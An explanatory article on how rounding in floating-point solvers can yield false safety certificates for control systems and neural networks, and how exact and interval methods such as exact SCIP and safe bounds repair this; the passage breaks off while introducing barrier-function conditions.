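# Can machine-found safety proofs from floating-point solvers be trusted?

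## What is a machine-found safety proof, and where does rounding enter it?

A machine-found safety proof is a mathematical argument, found by a computer program, that a system never does some specified bad thing. Researchers look for such proofs about control systems, ordinary software and neural networks. Many of the programs that find them compute with rounded numbers because hardware handles these very fast. But a proof can't rely on an inequality that only nearly holds, and rounding can make a calculation give the wrong answer about whether an inequality holds.

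### Safety properties and certificates

A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens, for any input or starting state in a given set. For a neural network f, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as the implication that if the input x lies in a set D_in, then the output f(x) lies in a set D_out. The best-known example is robustness, where D_in contains every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount, and D_out contains every output that leaves the photograph's label unchanged. Testing rarely settles such a claim, because D_in contains too many pictures to try.

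A *verifier* is a program that decides whether a safety property holds. Manino and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore use search, and often pass the numerical part to a *solver*.

A *certificate* is a mathematical object that lets anyone check a claim, such as "this system is safe", without repeating the search that led to it. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, illustrate the idea with a problem about graphs, which are points with lines between them. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A program that answers only yes or no gives its user nothing to check. A better program returns the colouring with every yes, and a closed loop with an odd number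 of lines with every no. The loop proves that no colouring exists, because colours would have to alternate around it, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd.

The solver has to search many candidates to find the colouring or the loop, while the *checker*, a smaller and separate program, only has to read through the list the solver found. The user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not how to prove the theorem that every uncolourable graph contains one. The checker is often simple enough to prove correct, even when proving the whole solver correct is impractical. Checking can still be slow if the certificate records a search with millions of branches.

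The simplest kind of safety certificate is a list of multipliers that proves a set of linear constraints contradictory. Suppose a system can reach a bad state only if x + 2y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 all hold. We can rewrite the last two as −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −1. If we multiply the three constraints by 1, 1 and 2 and add them, the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no such state exists. The multipliers (1, 1, 2) are the certificate.

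For polynomials, the usual certificate is a *sum of squares*. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is always positive because it equals (x − 2)² + 1. For systems that move over time, the certificate is a function that bounds the motion. A *Lyapunov function* is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves, so a system that starts where the function is small stays where it is small. If x changes at the rate −x, then V = x² changes at the rate −2x², which is never positive, so the system can't leave the region |x| ≤ 1. A *barrier function* also bounds the motion but has to meet weaker conditions. It is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe ones, and can't rise through zero as the system moves.

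Neural networks are often verified differently. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input and calculates limits for each layer in turn. If one input lies between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3, the first minus the second lies between −3 and −1, so a unit that takes this difference and replaces negative numbers with zero must output 0. The limits for the last layer either exclude the bad outputs or leave the question open.

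### Floating-point numbers

The numbers in these examples were small and whole, but in practice they are *floating-point numbers*. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines these as numbers of the form M × 2^(e−p+1), where M is a whole number called the *significand*, e is the *exponent*, and p is the precision of the format in bits. The absolute value of M must be less than 2^p. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. With p = 3, for example, the numbers from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and those from 4 up to 8 are 4, 5, 6 and 7.

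The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two floating-point numbers. IEEE 754, the 1985 standard that most processors follow, requires the machine to return the exact result, rounded to a floating-point number. Under the default rule, *round to nearest*, the machine returns the closest floating-point number, and if the exact result is halfway between two, it returns the one whose significand is even. The *rounding error* is the difference between the exact result and the number that the machine stores.

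The *unit roundoff*, u = 2^(−p), limits this error. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division,

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u,

where fl(…) stands for the machine's result. Numerical analysts call this the standard model. It comes with a condition on range: the exact result must be neither too large for the format nor too close to zero. A product of two tiny numbers can round to zero, which is an error of 100%.

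| Format | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (for neural networks) | 8 | 0.004 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| half | 11 | 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| single | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| double | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| quadruple | 113 | 9.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁹³² |

A rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ is enough to get a simple comparison wrong. The fraction 1/10 has no finite binary expansion, so a machine in double precision instead stores 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵, which is slightly more than a tenth, according to the Python manual page *Floating-Point Arithmetic*. The stored 0.2 is also slightly too large. According to *Why does 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004* (2023), the exact sum of the two stored numbers lies halfway between two neighbouring doubles, the lower of which is the stored value of 0.3. The machine breaks the tie by choosing the double with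 the even significand, which is the upper one. A program that tests whether 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 therefore gets the answer "false".

The order of the operations matters too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Just above 2⁵³, doubles are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. The same sum gives 1 when computed as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The standard model holds at every step of the first calculation, since the relative error of the addition is just under u and the subtraction is exact. But the addition's absolute error is 1, and the true answer is also 1, so the final result is wrong by 100%. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. The model bounds the error of each operation, and bounding the error of a whole calculation takes further work.

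### Rump's example

A natural reaction is to run the calculation again with more digits and see whether the answer moves. In 1983 the numerical analyst Siegfried Rump built an expression to show why this isn't enough:

333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b), with a = 77617 and b = 33096.

Rump (2010) reports that on the IBM mainframes of the time, single precision gave 1.172603, double precision gave 1.1726039400531, and extended precision, with about 34 decimal digits, gave 1.172603940053178. Each result agreed with the one before it, but the true value is −54767/66192, or about −0.827396, so even the sign was wrong.

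Everything before the last fraction adds up to exactly −2, but the machine got 0 for that part at all three precisions, so it returned a/(2b) alone. The cause is again cancellation. Cook (2019) splits the expression into two parts, each about 7.9 × 10³⁶ in size, which agree to 36 digits before they cancel, and quadruple precision holds only 34.

Current hardware behaves differently. Cook ran the expression in C++ and got −1.86 × 10³⁰ in single precision, −1.18 × 10²¹ in double and 1.1726 in quadruple. All three are wrong, but they are so far apart that nobody would trust them. It would be a mistake to conclude that modern arithmetic has cured the problem. Loh and Walster (2002), in *Rump's Example Revisited*, rewrote the expression so that the old misleading result comes back under IEEE 754, and Rump gives a short variant that does the same:

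21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b).

With the same a and b, this returns the familiar 1.1726 in single, double and 64-bit extended precision. In whole-number arithmetic, 55b² − 10a² is exactly −10, so the two largest terms add up to −10b². That leaves 11b² − 2a², which is 12,048,797,376 − 12,048,797,378 = −2. Rounding loses this −2 because the term 55b⁴ is about 6.6 × 10¹⁹, and numbers of that size are 8,192 apart in double precision and still 4 apart in extended precision.

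Agreement between precisions is therefore a useful test, but it doesn't prove that a result is correct. Rump is careful not to overstate the problem, and quotes the computer scientist William Kahan's view that numerical errors are too rare to worry about all the time but too common to ignore. That attitude is reasonable for engineering estimates, but not for a proof that has to cover every case in a set.

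### Exact fractions and intervals

Two kinds of arithmetic avoid the difficulty. *Exact rational arithmetic* computes with fractions whose numerators and denominators can be whole numbers of any length, so it rounds nothing. Python's fractions module does this, and it evaluates Rump's expression correctly. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so a solver's output converts without loss. But adding or multiplying fractions tends to lengthen their numerators and denominators, and after many operations the calculation can become very slow. Fractions also can't exactly represent most values of functions such as the exponential, because those values are irrational.

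*Interval arithmetic* keeps the speed of floating-point hardware. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, then rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the true value. IEEE 754 provides both rounding modes. Rump gives the example of x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, whose root closer to zero is very nearly −10⁻⁸. In double precision, the usual quadratic formula gives −0.745 × 10⁻⁸ without any warning. The same formula with intervals gives the range from −1.491 × 10⁻⁸ to −0.745 × 10⁻⁸, which is wide but contains the true root and shows how imprecise the result is.

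The intervals can grow far too wide. Interval subtraction treats two appearances of the same quantity as unrelated. If we know only that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15, then π − π gives the range −0.01 to 0.01. Rump replaced each operation in Newton's method for √2 with its interval version and started from the range 1.4 to 1.5. After five rounds, the range was −12.2 to 8.5. People who try intervals this way tend to give up on them. With the method redesigned for intervals, four rounds starting from the range 1 to 2 determine √2 to about 14 decimal places.

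### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "proved" for a false claim, and *complete* if it returns "proved" for every true one. Neither property implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues describe the opposite case, a program that searches for a counterexample and declares the property true if it finds none. This program is complete because a true property has no counterexample, but it isn't sound because it may miss a counterexample to a false one.

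Soundness matters most for safety, because an unsound verifier may produce a *false certificate*, one that passes as proof of a false claim, whereas an incomplete verifier only wastes time and fails to prove some true theorems. Methods that stay sound despite rounding are generally less complete, because they need some slack. They can show that a quantity is below 1 when it is 0.9, but they cannot show that it equals 1 when they have only an enclosure of it.

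### Where rounding enters

Rounding can occur in the solver's search, in the check of its answer, and in the running system, and its consequences differ considerably among the three.

Rounding in the search is harmless if the check is exact. Rump gives an example. Call a square matrix A non-singular if it sends no vector except zero to zero. To prove that A is non-singular, take any matrix R of the same size, compute I − RA (where I is the identity matrix), and add up the absolute values of the entries in each row. If every row total is below 1, A is non-singular. To see why, suppose A sent some non-zero vector x to zero. Then I − RA would send x to itself, which is impossible because a matrix with row totals below 1 shrinks the largest absolute entry of every non-zero vector.

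The best choice for R is the inverse of A, which a solver will compute with rounding errors, but the argument doesn't require R to be accurate. Let A have rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Its true inverse has rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Suppose a very inaccurate solver returns (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.5). Then I − RA has rows (−0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). The absolute values in each row add up to 0.4 and 0.3, both less than 1, so the proof still holds. If R had been much worse, a total would have reached 1 and the check would have failed. Errors in the search can therefore prevent a proof, but they can't produce a false one. The same is true if the solver has a bug or the certificate came from guesswork.

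This argument needs a certificate. If a solver reports only that a set of constraints has no solution, and the verifier accepts this without checking it, rounding errors in the search can make the verdict wrong. Linear and integer-programming solvers can fail in this way, and attacks on network verifiers have exploited such failures.

Rounding in the check is more dangerous, because no later step catches it. A computed certificate seldom satisfies its equations exactly. The *residual* is the amount by which it misses, and the *tolerance* is the largest violation that a solver treats as zero. Floating-point solvers need some tolerance, because otherwise they would reject 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3. But a checker that accepts small violations may accept one that matters, and a small residual alone doesn't show that an exact solution exists nearby.

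The matrix check above can run in floating point and remain rigorous. Rump computes RA − I twice, once with all operations rounding down and once with all of them rounding up, which gives a lower and an upper bound for every entry. If the programmer writes I − RA instead, the bounds are no longer valid, because the multiplication and the subtraction then need opposite rounding directions. Rounding can also change the problem as it is read in. In Rump's interval software, the command intval(0.1) makes an interval that does not contain one tenth, because the machine has already rounded 0.1 before the interval code receives it. When inputs are rounded this way, even an exact check proves a theorem about a slightly different problem.

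Most verifiers reason about a *real-number model*, the system as exact mathematics describes it, but the *deployed network* runs on hardware that rounds, so even a flawlessly checked proof may not hold for it. Manino and colleagues illustrate this with SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use as a building block. SoftSign provably never decreases in real numbers, but it can in single precision. There, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, while SoftSign of 15.00000286102294921875 is 0.937499940395355224609375, which is smaller. Adding 1 carries the second input past 16, where single-precision numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below it. The sum rounds up, so the denominator grows by proportionally more than the numerator.

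On some hardware, users can't easily specify what the running system computes. Boldo and colleagues found that the arithmetic of machine-learning processors is often so poorly documented that users have to work it out from specially designed numerical tests. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so, as Szász and colleagues stress, the same network can produce different outputs for the same input.

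## How can a linear or integer-programming solver report a false proof, and what makes its answer exact?

A *linear program* minimizes a linear expression, such as 2x + 3y, subject to linear inequalities. A *mixed-integer program* also requires some of the unknowns to be whole numbers. A verifier can describe the bad states with constraints of either kind, and if the solver finds no solution, the verifier reports that the system is safe. The error to worry about is therefore the solver reporting no solution when one exists.

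### Farkas' lemma and the residual

The multipliers (1, 1, 2) showed that x + 2y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 contradict one another. *Farkas' lemma* generalizes this example. Write the constraints as Ax ≤ b, where A holds the coefficients, x the unknowns and b the right-hand sides. The lemma states that Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some list of nonnegative multipliers y has y'A = 0 and y'b < 0. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results leaves the coefficients y'A on the left and the number y'b on the right. In the example, y'A = (0, 0) and y'b = −1.

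If such multipliers exist, no x can satisfy the constraints, because multiplying the constraints by y and adding them would give 0 = y'Ax ≤ y'b < 0, which is impossible. Checking a proof requires only this half of the lemma. The other half, that every contradictory system has such multipliers, is harder to prove.

A floating-point solver usually returns multipliers that almost cancel the variables, so y'A equals a small residual r instead of 0. Adding up the constraints then gives only r'x ≤ y'b, and whether this is a contradiction depends on how large x can get.

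Suppose there is one variable, with y'b = −0.5 and r = 10⁻⁹. The sum is then 10⁻⁹x ≤ −0.5. If x can range from −10⁹ to 10⁹, the left side can be as low as −1, so the inequality has solutions and the proof fails. If x must stay between −1000 and 1000, the same multipliers and residual give a valid proof, because the left side never falls below −10⁻⁶ and no allowed x satisfies the inequality.

It is easy to write down a system that behaves like this:

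(1 + 10⁻⁹)x − z ≤ −0.5 and z − x ≤ 0.

With multipliers (1, 1), the sum is the inequality above. A solver that treats 10⁻⁹ as zero will report that the system has no solution, but x = z = −500,000,000 satisfies both constraints exactly. The boundaries of the two constraints are lines with almost the same slope that cross very far away.

With many variables, we multiply the size of each residual by the largest absolute value its variable can take, and add up the products. If the total is smaller than the size of y'b, the contradiction is real. For example, ten thousand variables with absolute values up to 100,000, each with a residual of 10⁻⁹, give a total of 1, which is too large to confirm a contradiction when y'b = −0.5.

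### Tolerances and constraints that leak

Solvers normally compare violations with a fixed tolerance instead of running this test. Virtually all mixed-integer solvers combine floating-point arithmetic with tolerances, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), the release report of an open-source solver. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, has default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for whole numbers, according to its manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. A variable that should be 0 or 1 may therefore take the value 0.00001 and count as 0.

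These numbers look tiny, but what they mean depends on the scale of the problem. The same page gives the example of a variable confined to the range from −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, where the error may be half the range. SCIP, for its part, measures violations relative to the size of the constraint. Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024), in *MIP-DD*, give its rule: a solution x satisfies a'x ≤ b if

(a'x − b) / max{1, |b|, |a'x|} < δ.

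With δ = 10⁻⁶ and b = 1,000,000, a solution that violates the constraint by 1 still passes. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, violations can even exceed the tolerance on badly conditioned problems, where small changes in the data cause large changes in the solution.

The whole-number tolerance does the most damage in *big-M constraints*, which use a large constant M to switch other constraints on and off. Gurobi gives the example x ≤ 10⁶y, where x is at least 0 and y is 0 or 1. A planner might use it to say that goods can flow along a route only if the company pays to open it. The flow x should be 0 when y = 0, but the solver also accepts y = 10⁻⁵ as zero. The plan can then send up to ten units along the closed route while paying almost nothing to open it.

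Not every solver permits a tolerance of zero, and one that does may then reject true solutions because it can't compute them without rounding. It's better to make M smaller. If the modeller knows that x never exceeds 1000, the constraint x ≤ 1000y lets x reach only 0.01 when the solver treats y as 0. Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* also suggests an *indicator constraint*, which states the condition "if y = 0, then x = 0" directly. It can be more accurate but often takes more computation.

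Neural-network verifiers rely on the same device. Researchers call the unit that replaces negative numbers with zero a *ReLU*. If a verifier knows that its input z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, it can describe the output a with one variable d that is 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U·d, a ≤ z − L(1 − d).

The constraints force a = 0 when d = 0 and a = z when d = 1. The limits U and L serve as M. If U is 10⁶, a unit that should be off can output 10, which the next layer will multiply by its weights.

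This leak adds behaviour that the real network doesn't have, so by itself it causes only false alarms, which the verifier can expose by running the network on the supposed counterexample. False proofs have other causes. If the verifier rounds while calculating U and gets a value slightly too small, its constraints exclude some of the network's real behaviour. Large limits also magnify residuals, since an error of 10⁻⁶ in the coefficient of a variable that reaches 10⁶ contributes 1 to the sum. Researchers have built networks that use rounding to make a verifier of this kind give a wrong answer.

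### One wrong branch

Requiring variables to be whole numbers makes a problem much harder, and solvers handle this with *branch and bound*. *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) works through the small example of minimising 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets both variables take any value from 0 to 1. The minimum of this easier problem, the *relaxation*, is 3.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. Every permitted solution therefore has a value of at least 3.5, and so at least 4, because 2x₁ + 3x₂ is a whole number when x₁ and x₂ are. The solver then splits the problem on x₂. If x₂ = 0, the constraint becomes 3x₁ ≥ 4, which is impossible. If x₂ = 1, the relaxation's minimum is 13/3, so any whole-number solution has a value of at least 5. The solution (1, 1) has a value of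 exactly 5, so it is optimal.

Larger problems need many splits, which form a tree. The solver stops splitting at a *leaf*, where the relaxation has no solution, its bound shows that nothing below can beat the best solution so far, or its solution already consists of whole numbers. Rounding can safely influence which variable the solver splits on, since any choice gives a valid search, but every decision to discard a leaf has to be right. If the solver in Szeider's example wrongly found the case x₂ = 1 impossible, it would have discarded both cases and would report that the problem has no solution, even though (1, 1) is one.

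*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) describes a case in which the solver SCIP reported that a test problem, abbreviated AIM-200, had no solution, although it has one with an optimal value of 200. SCIP processed 7,414 leaves and wrongly discarded one of them. When Hoen and Gleixner shuffled the variables and constraints and ran SCIP again, it got 9,533 of 9,534 leaves right and gave the same wrong answer. If these constraints had described the unsafe states of a machine, the result would have been a false proof that the machine was safe.

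### How often solvers go wrong

Hoen and Gleixner tested how often such decisions fail by running SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver and then rechecking each leaf rigorously, with exact fractions where necessary. They used 57 problems that are easy for SCIP and 50 that earlier researchers had picked for their numerical difficulty.

No wrong decisions were found on 55 of the 57 easy problems, though SCIP ran out of time on six of those 55. Of the other two, one still ended with the right answer, and the other was wrong only from the eleventh digit. On the difficult set, SCIP made at least one wrong decision on 25 of the 50 problems. Errors affected about 0.005% of the 8.4 million leaves of the search trees in the difficult set, compared with 0.0002% of 20 million in the easy set. This is an excellent record for factory scheduling, but a single wrong leaf can invalidate a safety proof.

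Some of the wrong answers were far off. On the problem BERND2, SCIP returned 11,209.06 in both orderings, and the two results agreed to eleven digits, but the true optimum is 113,091.47. As with Rump's expression, agreement between runs was no evidence of correctness. On ALU10_7, SCIP accepted a solution with the value 83, while every exact solution has a value above 1.2 million. An error like that would raise a false alarm in a verifier. Even so, the verifier shouldn't dismiss the alarm and call the system safe, because the solver may have used the false solution to discard other branches.

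Tightening the feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ removed many, but not all, of the false solutions. It also made the search trees larger, which gave the solver more chances to err, and Hoen and Gleixner could no longer verify the result for one problem that they had verified at the looser tolerance.

The open-source solver HiGHS has also returned wrong answers. *Enhancing Presolve in Mixed Integer Programming by Combining Probing and Dual Fixing* reports a 2026 experiment in which version 1.14.0 gave a wrong optimal value for the problem map10 under one random seed. After the researchers added a new simplification technique, HiGHS gave two more wrong values, −494.66 instead of −495 for map10 under another seed and 6205.84 instead of 6205.21 for blp-ar98. In both runs it had wrongly ruled out a better solution. To check whether their own code was at fault, the researchers passed the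 simplified problems to the commercial solver CPLEX, which found the correct values under all five seeds they tried.

In the mailing-list post *CLP/CBC Problem*, Winterer (2023) reported a small model that the open-source solver CBC declared infeasible but the commercial solvers CPLEX and Xpress handled without trouble. When Winterer stopped requiring one variable to be a whole number, CBC gave the correct answer too. The post doesn't establish whether rounding or a programming error caused the failure.

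Evidence about commercial solvers is less detailed, because outsiders can't inspect every decision in a closed program the way Hoen and Gleixner did with SCIP, but commercial solvers can fail too. Many leading solvers of the early 2000s failed on a published example whose coefficients were all small whole numbers. MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of test problems, marks 193 of its problems as numerically troublesome, partly because, as Hoen and Gleixner explain, different solvers gave inconsistent results on them.

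### A bound that errors can't make false

One fix is to keep using the fast solver without trusting its numbers. In 2004, Neumaier and Shcherbina published a way to do this that needs very little mathematics.

Suppose we want a lower bound on c'x, where Ax ≥ b and every variable has a lower and an upper limit, so that x lies in a box. Take any list of multipliers y with no negative entries. For every x that satisfies the constraints,

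c'x = y'Ax + (c − A'y)'x ≥ y'b + (c − A'y)'x.

The equality only adds and subtracts y'Ax. The inequality holds because Ax ≥ b and y isn't negative. The last term depends on x, but it can't be smaller than its minimum over the box, so

c'x ≥ y'b + min over the box of (c − A'y)'x.

This minimum occurs when each variable is at its lower limit if its coefficient in c − A'y is positive and at its upper limit if the coefficient is negative.

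The argument holds even if y is far from optimal. In Szeider's example, the best multiplier for the constraint 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 is 1.5, which gives a first term of 1.5 × 4 = 6. The remaining coefficients are 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 and 3 − 3 = 0, whose minimum over the box is −2.5, so the bound is 3.5. If a solver returns 1.4 instead, the first term is 5.6, the coefficients are −2.2 and 0.2, and the bound is 5.6 − 2.2 = 3.4. With 1.6, the bound is 6.4 − 2.8 − 0.2, also 3.4. Both bounds are slightly weaker than the best one but still true, and after rounding up to a whole number, all three multipliers prove that the cost is at least 4.

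The same formula can check a claim that constraints have no solution. We set c to zero, so that c'x is always 0. If the formula then gives a positive lower bound, the constraints are contradictory. This is the residual test from the beginning, and it explains why a range of ±1000 made that proof valid. If the solver returns a slightly negative multiplier, we can replace it with zero before applying the formula.

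The bound must still be computed with exact fractions or interval arithmetic, so that the final rounding goes down. The signs in the formulas must also be right. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina had printed for one form of the problem. Dozens of later papers had cited Neumaier and Shcherbina's article, and none had reported the errors. Guilbeau and colleagues noticed them only because their own software produced contradictory results, and they first had to rule out other causes.

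A small investment problem with a true minimum of −18,000 shows the effect of the misprint. The printed formula gives a supposedly rigorous lower bound of −3,022.57, which is false because it is above the minimum. The corrected formula gives −18,962.81, which is valid. On a related problem with a minimum of about 14,667, the misprinted formula gives −30,333, a valid bound but too low to be useful. A programmer who tested only that problem might have blamed the method for the weak bound and kept the faulty code.

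The limits on the variables also need a proof. If the user assumes that x is below 1000 but the constraints allow more, the bound may be wrong. If a variable has no limit, the minimum over the box can be minus infinity, so the formula gives no useful bound. Network verifiers can meet this requirement because their inputs have limits and they already calculate limits for every unit, provided they round those calculations outward.

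### Exact linear programming and the hybrid method

Exact linear programming solvers find a candidate answer with floating-point arithmetic and use fractions only to check it, because calculating with fractions is slow. If a linear program has a minimum, it usually lies at a corner of the permitted region, where certain constraints hold with equality. A list called the *basis* identifies the corner and contains no rounded numbers, so the solver can take it from a floating-point run and recompute the corner by solving linear equations exactly.

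QSopt_ex is a solver of this kind. It finds a basis in double precision, computes the corresponding corner in fractions, and tests whether it is optimal. If it isn't, QSopt_ex continues the search with more digits and tests again. Cook, Koch and colleagues (2010) report in *An exact rational mixed-integer programming solver* that it usually takes no more than two to five times as long as floating-point solvers. But branch and bound has to solve a linear program at almost every node of its search tree. They cite an earlier experiment in which a mixed-integer solver that called QSopt_ex for each of these linear programs was a hundred to a thousand times slower than commercial solvers.

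Their method therefore combines two kinds of arithmetic in one search tree. An exact process stores the problem and the best solution as fractions, and a floating-point process does most of the computation, including solving the relaxation at each branch. If the floating-point solver reports no solution, the program checks this with a safe test, and solves the linear program exactly if the test fails. If it reports a minimum, the program computes a safe bound from the multipliers, and discards the branch only if that bound, with no tolerance, shows that the branch can't improve on the best exact solution. If the approximate solution appears to consist of whole numbers, the program solves the relaxation exactly before accepting a solution. Otherwise it splits the branch and continues.

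The fast process can't store coefficients such as 1/10 exactly, so Cook and colleagues give it a slightly looser problem, whose constraints every solution of the true problem also satisfies. A proof that the looser problem has no solution therefore also proves that the true problem has none.

One study compared four ways to get a safe bound for the first relaxation of each of 155 test problems. "Shifting" is the box formula above. "Project and shift", described in the abstract of *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, repairs the multipliers without needing limits on the variables.

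| Way to get a safe bound | Problems with no finite bound | Added time (shifting = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 43 | 1.0 |
| Project and shift | 5 | 7.1 |
| Recompute the basis exactly | 2 | 1.9 |
| Solve exactly | 0 | 3.0 |

Project and shift looks slow here because it does most of its computation once, at the start, and reuses the result in the rest of the tree. No single method was best in every case, so the program tries shifting first and uses one of the others if that fails.

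Within an hour per problem, floating-point branch and bound solved 50 of the 155 problems. The best version of the hybrid solved 45 of those exactly, usually taking at most ten times as long. The fully exact version, which solves every relaxation exactly, solved only 30. On the 24 problems that all the versions solved, the average time was about 29 seconds for floating point, 40 for the hybrid and 147 for the fully exact version. The floating-point program in the comparison lacked the extra techniques that make modern solvers fast, so these times may understate the slowdown from exactness.

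Hoen and Gleixner's later study supports the idea behind the hybrid. Using only floating-point arithmetic, they could confirm 94% of the leaves in their easy set and more than 99% in the difficult set. On problems with unbounded variables, the shares fell to 65% and 95%, and the exact solver had to handle many more leaves.

### Exact SCIP and its price

Most progress since 2010 has come from making those extra techniques safe. One of them is the *cutting plane*, an added inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones don't. Cutting planes shrink the relaxation and improve its bounds, but they are another source of false proofs, because rounding can change the inequality enough to exclude a true solution. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) calls a method of generating cutting planes *safe* if it guarantees that all true solutions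 satisfy every inequality it produces.

If all variables are non-negative, rounding the coefficients on the left of a ≤ inequality down and the number on the right up can only weaken the inequality, so the rounding is safe. Variables with a limit can be shifted to make them non-negative. Eifler and Gleixner (2022), in *Safe Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts for Exact Rational MIP*, added cuts rounded this way to an exact version of SCIP and raised the number of solves on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark from 132 to 136. Some exact linear programs became extremely slow because the fractions in the cuts had very long denominators. When they limited the denominators to 131,072 and weakened the inequalities to compensate, the number of solves rose to 145.

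Some techniques save less time in an exact solver. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024), in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, added to exact SCIP two methods that solvers use to rule out branches early. One tightens the limits on variables, and the other learns new constraints from branches that have already failed. Together they cut the running time by 23%, compared with 44.5% in a floating-point version with similar features. An exact solver has to keep working on a branch until it has a real contradiction, while a floating-point solver may discard the branch once it is infeasible to within its tolerance.

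SCIP 10.0, from November 2025, was the first release to offer users an exact mode. This mode reads 0.1 as exactly one tenth and simplifies the problem using fractions. When faster methods for computing safe bounds fail, by default it uses SoPlex, an exact linear programming solver. It also repairs promising approximate solutions by fixing whole-number variables at their nearest integers and solving exactly for the rest. The mode covers only linear constraints, so it can't handle a network unit with a smooth curve unless someone first replaces the curve with straight pieces or bounds.

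Hojny and colleagues measured the slowdown on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, with three random seeds per problem and a two-hour limit per run. The average times here are geometric means over the 350 runs that at least one setting solved.

| SCIP setting | Runs solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s |
| Floating point, only features that exact mode has | 235 | 1,059 s |
| Floating point, all features | 342 | 255 s |

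Exact solving was about 11 times slower than ordinary SCIP and solved fewer than half as many runs. But 107 of the 181 missing runs were already missing in the restricted floating-point version, so more than half of the gap comes from leaving out techniques that nobody has yet made safe in SCIP. Further engineering could recover some of it. With equal features, exact solving was about 3 to 4 times slower. These averages cover planning and logistics problems, among others, and the slowdown on a particular verification problem could be much larger or smaller.

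Users of a commercial solver may be able to keep using it. Szeider's program Vorc runs its own branch and bound and gets multipliers from Gurobi, but doesn't rely on them being accurate. It replaces each multiplier with a nearby fraction that has a limited denominator, for example 1/3 for 0.333333. It then adds up the constraints exactly and uses the limits on the variables to close any remaining gap in the coefficients. This is the same safe bound as before, computed in fractions. If this fails, Vorc raises the limit on the denominators, from 10⁶ up to 10¹⁸. On 223 MIPLIB problems, with an hour for each, Vorc solved 14 that exact SCIP couldn't, and exact SCIP solved 26 that Vorc couldn't.

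Exact arithmetic does not prevent programming errors. SCIP has more than a million lines of code, and Hoen and colleagues count 51 documented fixes to its mixed-integer solving between versions 8.0.1 and 8.1.1. In one case, a simplification routine calculated the largest possible value of a sum as 153,600 instead of 313,600, and SCIP returned a wrong solution under certain settings. The user's report had been open for more than three years. Because the mistake was in the logic, exact arithmetic would have given the same wrong value. For this reason, exact SCIP can also record the steps behind its answer in a certificate, in the VIPR format, for a separate checker to verify.

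## When does a numerically found sum of squares prove that a system stays safe?

Linear constraints can describe a ReLU network, but many physical systems follow curved paths, and a safety proof has to cover every moment of the motion. Researchers usually find the Lyapunov or barrier function for such a proof by using a solver to search for sums of squares. As with linear programs, the solver's answer is only approximate. Whether researchers can turn it into a proof depends mostly on how much slack the inequalities leave.

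### From motion to polynomials

Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate f(x). Any smooth function V of the state then changes at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x),

which multiplies the slope of V in each direction by the speed in that direction and adds up the results. In symbols, the conditions on a Lyapunov function for a resting point at 0 are

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and −dV/dt ≥ 0 for all x.

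For a barrier function B, they are

B ≤ 0 on the starting states, B > 0 on the unsafe states, and −dB/dt > 0 wherever the model applies.

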